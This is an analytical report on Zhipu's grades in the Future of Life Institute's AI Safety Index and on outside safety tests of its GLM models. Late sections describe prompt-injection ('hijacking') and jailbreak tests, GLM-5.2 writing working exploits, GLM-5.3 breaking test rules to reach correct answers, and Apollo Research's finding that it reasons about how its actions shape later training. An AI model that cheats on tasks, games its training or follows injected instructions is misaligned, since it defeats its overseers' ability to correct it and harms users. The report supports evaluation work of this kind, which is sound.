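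The Information Sharing indicators were largely new. The 2024 version covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers and what company leaders said about catastrophic risks. By July 2025 the Future of Life Institute was also asking whether companies published their behaviour specifications and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot). Reviewers credited only Anthropic and xAI for publishing system prompts, but they did credit Zhipu for answering the survey.

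Zhipu's Current Harms grade fell by half a point. Reviewers criticised Zhipu, Meta and DeepSeek for releasing model weights, though they acknowledged that people who run a model themselves get the most privacy. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named Zhipu as one of two companies that didn't train on users' conversations by default. In July 2025 it named only Anthropic. Zhipu may have changed its practice, or FLI may have found better evidence than the survey answer it had used before.

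The missed Seoul deadline clearly came up only in the Safety Frameworks domain. The Future of Life Institute wrote that Zhipu got an F for having no framework "even though" it had promised one in Seoul. Zhipu's score in this domain fell from 0.35 to zero, which lowered its overall score by only 0.06. DeepSeek, which had never made the promise, also got zero.

The panel advised Zhipu to publish the promised framework, do more risk assessment and put the results in its model cards. FLI said these steps would take "relatively modest effort".

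### December 2025: back to a D

With GLM-4.6, Zhipu's grade rose by almost exactly as much as it had fallen. Its Risk Assessment score rose from 0.35 to 1.50, and the Future of Life Institute praised it for letting outside evaluators publish without censorship and for having them test its model before using it widely inside the company.

The evidence for that praise was thin. It came from Zhipu's survey answers, and the grading sheet is unclear about what the evaluators tested. The Future of Life Institute describes the scope of CAICT's work as "general safety issues" in one place, and refers to outside evaluations of situational awareness, scheming and offensive cyber skills in another. These are very different kinds of test, and the sheet has no results from either.

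Most of the improvement also wasn't particular to Zhipu. The seven companies that appeared in both editions gained 0.84 points on average, so Zhipu's gain of 1.15 was about 0.3 above average. DeepSeek's Risk Assessment score rose from zero to 1.00, although FLI found no dangerous-capability tests or outside testing to report for it in either edition. For the later edition, two reviewers, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng, joined the panel, and FLI added its note on Chinese regulation. Either change could have raised DeepSeek's grade, but the note can't easily explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gained between 0.7 and 0.9 points.

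Scores for Safety Frameworks followed a similar pattern. Zhipu rose from zero to 0.88 and DeepSeek from zero to 0.55, while Alibaba Cloud, new to the index, also got 0.55. None of the three had published a framework. If reviewers now gave any large Chinese developer roughly 0.55, about 0.33 of Zhipu's score was specific to Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) mentioned two possible reasons: Zhipu's investment in a safety team, and its commitment to disclose system prompts to regulators if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. FLI also wrote that all three companies "received failing marks" in this domain, which contradicts the D- in its own table.

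Zhipu's Information Sharing score rose by 0.92 points. Reviewers acknowledged Zhang Peng's signature on the superintelligence statement and China's mandatory incident reporting. But DeepSeek gained 1.74 points without answering the survey, so the signature can't be the main reason Chinese companies did better.

Zhipu's scores may have changed partly because FLI twice moved its indicator for lobbying on safety regulation. The indicator was in the transparency domain in December 2024, in Governance in July 2025 and in Information Sharing from December 2025. Reviewers had criticised several American companies for their lobbying but not Zhipu, so the indicator probably helped Zhipu in whichever domain it was in. Zhipu's scores fit this pattern, with Information Sharing going from 2.17 to 1.00 to 1.92 and Governance from 1.18 to 1.35 to 1.08.

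Other companies' scores fit this explanation too. When the index stopped counting lobbying under Governance in December 2025, scores in that domain rose for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which reviewers had marked down for lobbying, while they fell for Anthropic and xAI, which had received credit for supporting some regulation. This is suggestive but not proof, because other things changed at the same time, such as OpenAI's corporate structure. Still, Zhipu's lower Governance score is not good evidence that its governance got worse.

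Zhipu's Existential Safety score rose from zero to 0.33, which is still an F. Reviewers liked that Zhipu was working on a plan for existential risk. The Future of Life Institute described the company's monitoring and control mechanism as relatively concrete, though inadequate for "powerful scheming AI".

Current Harms stayed at exactly 1.00. Zhipu's fifth place meant little, because only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba in eighth.

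### July 2026: down to a D-

Zhipu's score fell by 0.24 points between December 2025 and July 2026. FLI no longer published decimal scores for the domains, so the table shows the range of possible change for each pair of grades.

| Domain | Grade | Change in points | Most likely reason | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ to F | Down at least 0.81 | Harsher grading, and Zhipu no longer claimed outside testing | How much each mattered, and whether Zhipu tested less |
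| Current Harms | D to C- | Up 0.70 to 0.99 | Good benchmark results for a newer model | The effect of two new indicators |
| Safety Frameworks | D- to D- | Between -0.18 and +0.11 | Still no framework, and similar credit for other things | Whether the score rose or fell |
| Existential Safety | F to F | Between -0.33 and +0.36 | None apparent | Whether the score rose or fell |
| Governance and Accountability | D to F | Down at least 0.39 | Harsher grading of companies that publish little | Whether anything changed inside Zhipu |
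| Information Sharing | C- to D | Down 0.63 to 0.92 | Lower grades for all the Chinese companies | The panel's reasons |

The panel had changed again, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman leaving and Robert Trager joining. Newman and Trager both specialise in governance, so the change may have affected the governance grades most, but FLI doesn't disclose who graded what.

#### Risk Assessment

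Zhipu's evidence was clearly weaker in this domain. In December 2025 the panel had praised Zhipu's outside testing, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded that the company had commissioned none before release. FLI found a cybersecurity result, GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, but noted that Zhipu had presented it as a measure of performance, not as part of a risk assessment. FLI also found no details of any safety evaluation and no bug bounty programme, which would pay outsiders to report flaws.

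The panel seems to have become stricter as well. DeepSeek and Alibaba fell from 1.00 to an F, although FLI found almost nothing to report about either company in both editions. Anthropic and OpenAI dropped from B to C+. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Google DeepMind kept the same letter and only Meta improved. Harsher grading could account for at least 0.3 points of Zhipu's fall, since DeepSeek and Alibaba lost at least that much without any visible change in evidence.

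Zhipu had been half a point ahead of those two companies, and its claims about outside testing are the obvious reason. It may have lost that lead when it stopped making those claims, though the unpublished decimals could still show part of it. If Zhipu's earlier claims were exaggerated and its 2026 answer was more accurate, it lost marks for being more honest, which is awkward for an index that depends on companies' own reports.

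#### Current Harms

The safety benchmark results are the strongest evidence of real improvement. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Zhipu to "substantially improve" its models' robustness and trustworthiness. At that time it had no result for GLM-4.6 on Stanford's HELM Safety, one of the four sets of safety benchmarks. By July 2026 it had results for GLM-5.1 on all four. The table compares GLM-5.1 with models from the seven other companies that had results.

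| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.1 | Range for all eight | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Refusing requests that break regulations or company policies | 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 1st |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.62 | Joint 3rd |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | Six tests, including honesty and resistance to misuse | 54.5 | 34.8 to 69.3 | 4th |
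| HELM Safety | Resisting harmful requests and avoiding bias, without refusing harmless requests | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.98 | 6th |

GLM-5.1 came first on AIR-Bench, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.93. It came second to GPT-5.5 on a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. It was weakest on two parts of HELM Safety, where it scored lowest of the eight. One part uses simple harmful requests, and the other checks the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

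The dashboard's result for hazardous virology questions is much more worrying, and more relevant to Seoul. A model ought to refuse these questions, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives GLM-5.1 a score of 98.4. FLI describes the test as measuring refusals but counts lower scores as better when it calculates the average, so GLM-5.1 appears to have failed to refuse 98.4% of the questions. On that reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Max and Mistral Large 3 did slightly worse, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 refused more than half.

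A framework would set a threshold for this kind of risk. But this test is one of six on a dashboard, and the dashboard is one of nine indicators, so a company can still get a C- when its model does very badly on the test. A company could also let its model answer such questions on purpose because they are useful in legitimate research. Zhipu hasn't said whether it does.

Two new indicators make the improvement harder to interpret. The one on incidents may have helped Zhipu, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described serious incidents or lawsuits at several companies in its summary of the domain, but none at Zhipu. The one on military use is less favourable. FLI noted US allegations that Zhipu supports the Chinese military, which the company denies. FLI also recorded an official Chinese finding that Zhipu's Qingyan chatbot collected more information than users had authorised.

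Better benchmark results are the most convincing explanation for Zhipu's higher grade, although FLI didn't give a reason for it. Grades didn't rise generally, since DeepSeek and Meta both fell from D+ to D-. Alibaba, whose benchmark results the panel praised, rose from D+ to C-.

#### Governance and Information Sharing

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't cite worse conduct by Zhipu in its explanation of the Governance grades. The number of indicators stayed at four, and Zhipu declined to describe its whistleblowing policy in both editions. DeepSeek also fell from D to F, and Alibaba from D+ to D-. FLI says some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Zhipu's Governance grade therefore depends heavily on how each reviewer scores missing information.

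Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, between the two editions. A reviewer could see the listing as a source of extra disclosure or extra pressure for profit, but FLI didn't mention it in its explanation of the domain.

Zhipu's fall in Information Sharing is the hardest to explain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used ten indicators in both editions, Zhipu answered both surveys and Zhang's signature still counted. DeepSeek lost at least 0.75 points and Alibaba at least 0.25, so Zhipu's loss of 0.63 to 0.92 is in line with theirs. Reviewers may have given less credit for obeying Chinese law, which FLI had singled out in December 2025 but didn't mention in its July summary of the domain. Zhipu had also stopped claiming that it had published a framework, which could have lowered its score on the Seoul indicator. Without the reviewers' individual grades, nobody outside FLI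 can separate these causes.

### Did Zhipu follow the advice?

In three consecutive editions of the index, the panel has told Zhipu to publish its safety framework, and Zhipu hasn't done so. The most detailed request came in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a full framework and governance structure with clear risk areas, mitigations and decision-making processes. The July 2026 advice left out those details. The panel has also asked twice for a whistleblowing policy, without success.

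Zhipu seems to have acted on the Future of Life Institute's advice about benchmarks. In December 2025 the institute specifically mentioned tests of "system and operational risks" and content risks. In July 2026 GLM-5.1 had the best scores of the eight models in both of those AIR-Bench categories, 0.94 and 0.92, and Zhipu's list no longer included the advice. The list also no longer included a suggestion that Zhipu consider signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

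However, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word, in the July 2026 edition of its index. They include that edition's harshest comment on Zhipu, that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. They also refer to a lack of reported whistleblowing incidents at all three companies, although elsewhere FLI cites documented retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba. The criticism of Zhipu may well be fair, but it is a general judgment about Chinese developers that does little to distinguish Zhipu from the others.

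### Why no framework earns a D- and not an F

Zhipu's D- for Safety Frameworks is higher than the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own grading scale suggests. FLI explained that it gave all four companies without a framework some credit for signing relevant safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu and Alibaba got a little more credit for having dedicated safety teams.

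DeepSeek and Mistral got credit for signing but still received Fs, so signing alone wasn't enough to reach the 0.7 points needed for a D-. The credit for safety teams probably made the difference. Alibaba rose from an F, with a score of 0.55, in December 2025 to a D- in July 2026 after reviewers recognised the work of its safety teams, though it had still not published a framework or answered the survey.

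The extra credit is defensible because one of the domain's four indicators, risk governance, covers whether a company has clear owners for its risks and a culture of safety. A safety team is relevant to both. But the domain is supposed to evaluate published frameworks, and a team can't substitute for a written rule about when to stop. Zhipu's staff might know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities but have no authority to block its release.

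Even if every reviewer had given Zhipu zero for Safety Frameworks, its overall score would have been between 0.71 and 0.77, which is still a D-. This grade is therefore not a reliable sign of whether Zhipu has a framework, and the evidence behind it is more useful for that question.

### Did signing in Seoul make a difference?

Signing the Seoul commitments made no visible difference to the July 2026 grades of the four companies without a framework, two of which had signed.

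| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Overall grade and score | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |
| Risk Assessment | F | F | F | F |
| Current Harms | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | F | D- | F | F |
| Information Sharing | D | D | D- | D- |

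In both Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing, the areas most relevant to the pledge, one signatory and one non-signatory share the higher grade, and the other two companies share the lower one. The two signatories average 0.61 overall and the two non-signatories 0.67. With only four companies, other differences, such as Mistral's poor benchmark results, could easily hide a small effect of signing. The Future of Life Institute also reported that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, while Zhipu's have signed warnings about them.

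Credit for signing the pledge and penalties for breaking it could also have cancelled out. Either way, a company that signed and did nothing ended up with almost the same score as one that never signed. The grades therefore give a signatory little reason to keep the pledge, beyond whatever any company would gain by publishing a framework.

Publishing a safety framework did improve companies' scores, at least at first. Zhipu, Meta and xAI had all signed the Seoul pledge, and all three scored 0.35 for Safety Frameworks in December 2024. By July 2025 Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft, and the Future of Life Institute gave each of them 1.50, while Zhipu got zero. A 1.50 in that category would have raised Zhipu's overall score from 0.62 to 0.87 and its grade from F to D-.

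That advantage has since shrunk for companies with weak frameworks. In July 2026 xAI got a D for a published framework that, according to the Future of Life Institute, had no defined decision-making authority and no oversight body. Zhipu, which had published nothing, got a D-, one step lower. Zhipu would still gain from publishing a framework as good as Meta's, but a vague document written to satisfy the panel might hardly change its grade.

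## How have other raters judged Zhipu?

Organisations that grade companies' safety policies mostly leave Zhipu out, because it hasn't published one. But others can test its AI models directly, since anyone can download GLM. They have found that GLM-5.2 refuses most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but helps build attacks when the user states no purpose. It also answers more sensitive biology questions than American models.

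### Raters of published policies

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card on the sixteen original signatories. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, it announced that most of them had not fully kept the promise, and gave Mistral, Meta and xAI as examples. Zhipu had published nothing, so it must have been among them. But a company that had published a reasonable framework with one part missing would also have been included, so the finding doesn't show how far Zhipu was behind the others.

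Most other policy raters start from the documents that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit against established risk management practice. The median score was 18%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored only 54%. Zhipu had no framework to score, which is also why it is missing from METR's list.

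In 2025 SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak", but it too has no policy from Zhipu to assess.

As a result, companies that publish weak frameworks get low public scores, while Zhipu gets no score. A reader who saw only these lists could easily miss that Zhipu had made the same promise. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) avoid this problem by choosing the companies first and then looking for their documents.

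### Government tests of GLM-5.2

The most detailed outside assessment of a Zhipu model is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, a US government centre, which completed it on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, several of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, and Chinese open-weight models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

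Some of the tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent that reads it work for the attacker. Others used publicly shared jailbreaks.

| What CAISI tested | Size of the test | How GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing hacking requests with a stated malicious purpose | 30 requests, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
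| Refusing to develop working attacks on software | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Refusing sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions | Answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones |
| Resisting publicly known hijacking attacks | The best of 31 attacks, for four malicious tasks and three routes (email, calendar and documents) | No attack succeeded |
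| Resisting hijacking attacks tailored to the model | One malicious task, five runs | Held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones |

GLM-5.2's refusals on hacking seem to depend heavily on how the user presents the request. It would probably refuse to help someone break into a bank's network, but it would probably write a working attack, if it could, for someone who gave it a vulnerable program and asked for one. Security researchers have good reasons to make the second kind of request, so a model that always refused it would be much less useful, but criminals can make the same request without mentioning their motives.

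The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The result shows that GLM-5.2's refusals are weaker than those of the American models, but not how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

The comparison with American models is also slightly uneven. For the safeguard tests, CAISI left on the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic run around their models, whereas GLM-5.2 had only the refusals Zhipu had trained into it. That fairly represents what people get when they download GLM, but it may be unfair to Zhipu's own hosted service, which CAISI didn't test and which could have extra filters. On the other hand, CAISI didn't test copies of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so its results understate how easily a determined user could misuse the model.

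CAISI noted that Zhipu hadn't reported any results for GLM-5.2 on hacking skill, hijacking or safeguards. Zhipu later published an ExploitBench score of 24.4% for the model, close to the 21.4% that CAISI had measured with its own version of the test, which suggests that Zhipu didn't inflate the score by much. CAISI's figures for the American models, with their outer filters switched off, were 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the general public.

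In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AISI tested GLM-5.2 only on hacking. It gave the model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, the hardest of which usually need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, an older model. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results on individual tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks. Safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task until the testers tried again, but AISI mentions no refusals by GLM-5.2.

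### Private tests of GLM-5.2

SaferAI rates policies and also tests models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. The article doesn't give the number of tasks, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

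SaferAI's result seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. The results probably differ because SaferAI set technical tasks, similar to the ten on which CAISI also recorded no refusals, and didn't state a criminal purpose. If so, three separate testers found the same weakness. TechCrunch, which first reported the test, asked Zhipu about it but got no answer.

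Two security companies were more complimentary, but about how useful Zhipu's model is rather than how safe. Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, both skills that defenders need, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry also suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a kind of illegal copy, trained on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios reported this as an unproven claim, and Zhipu didn't respond to its request for comment.

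### Tests of GLM-5.3

In Anthropic's September 2026 analysis, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). In a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Neither gap is large enough to show that one model is better than the other. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on that second test, and Anthropic interprets the change as crossing a threshold.

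An Anthropic researcher also left GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Vonk estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200.

Fasano and colleagues note in Anthropic's analysis that CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, which also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but this comparison needs more caution because Anthropic was testing its own product.

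Two other groups looked at how GLM-5.3 behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that the model violated instructions during testing and, in a separate evaluation, that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. A model that breaks a test's rules to get the right answer might also ignore limits that a user sets on real work.

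Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions might affect its later training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The researchers hadn't tried to provoke this, and the tasks didn't mention training. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well until its training ended, so that its developer wouldn't correct those goals. In the paper's examples, though, GLM-5.3 appeared to believe it was protecting the goals its developer wanted. The findings are a reason for Zhipu to investigate, but they are far from proof that the model is deceptive.

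### Trackers with no published finding on GLM

Some trackers follow many models at once, but their main findings reveal little about Zhipu. In 2025 Concordia AI launched a platform that monitors 15 leading developers in four areas, which are hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its introduction, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as examples. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Neither finding is specific to GLM, and an industry average could hide a company much better or worse than the rest.

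The same caution applies to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

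Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst overall. This finding can't simply be applied to Zhipu, because the tracker's main page shows no result for a GLM model and the cheating benchmark includes only 20 models. Openness is also a poor guide to a model's score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose weights are private, cheated in 62.8% of the tests.

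DeepSeek, another Chinese company, paid Concordia AI to assess its model for the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and published the report in November without letting DeepSeek review or veto the findings. Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledge and DeepSeek had not, but in its latest survey answers Zhipu reported no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

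### How independent are the raters of one another?

The policy raters are not fully independent of one another. FLI borrows indicators and evidence from SaferAI, so agreement between them about a framework would count for less than two separate judgments. METR, The Midas Project and FLI are all responding to the same missing framework at Zhipu. Their agreement makes it very unlikely that one of them overlooked an existing framework, but it is not evidence of how Zhipu manages risk in private.

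The model testers ran their own experiments, so their agreement means more. Their results on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 could not have influenced the July index, because both models came out after FLI's cut-off date for evidence. Their methods still overlap somewhat. CAISI, Anthropic and Zhipu have all used ExploitBench, which consists of 41 flaws in a single component of Chrome, so agreement on a model's score confirms that it is good at attacking that component, but not necessarily other software. CAISI also ran its version with Inspect, a testing tool from AISI. AISI's 70 tasks and simulated networks are a more independent check.

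The people and institutions involved are also connected. David Krueger, one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, was a founding research director at AISI. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List. Anthropic sells competing models and has the highest grade in the index.

American officials and a competitor could both gain from making Zhipu look dangerous. But CAISI also published results favorable to the company, including GLM-5.2's perfect record against known hijacking attacks. It would have had little reason to do so if it only wanted to discredit a Chinese developer. Because the weights are public, Zhipu or anyone else with enough hardware can check many of the claims.

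### Do the tests support the index's grades?

The tests broadly support the C- that Zhipu got for Current Harms. GLM-5.1 came first on AIR-Bench's refusal tests but refused almost none of the hazardous virology questions. CAISI found similarly mixed results for GLM-5.2. It also found the model somewhat safer than other Chinese open-weight models, which fits Zhipu's narrow lead over Alibaba and larger lead over DeepSeek.

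Zhipu's F for Risk Assessment concerns the company's own work before a release, so tests of a finished model can't show whether Zhipu deserved it. But CAISI noted that Zhipu had reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, which supports the index's criticism of how little the company discloses.

On hacking, the tests are more worrying than the benchmark results in the index. GLM-5.2 complied with all ten of CAISI's attack-building tasks, even though its predecessor, GLM-5.1, ranked first on AIR-Bench. AIR-Bench scores also don't measure how much harm a model could do if it agreed to help, which matters more for GLM-5.3 because it is better at hacking.

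Hijacking is the main area where Zhipu's test results are better than its grades. None of the index's 37 indicators deals specifically with hijacking, so GLM-5.2's good results might not count toward the company's grades in the next edition. They would matter to a business that lets GLM read its email, but resistance to hijacking offers no protection when the person giving the instructions is the attacker.
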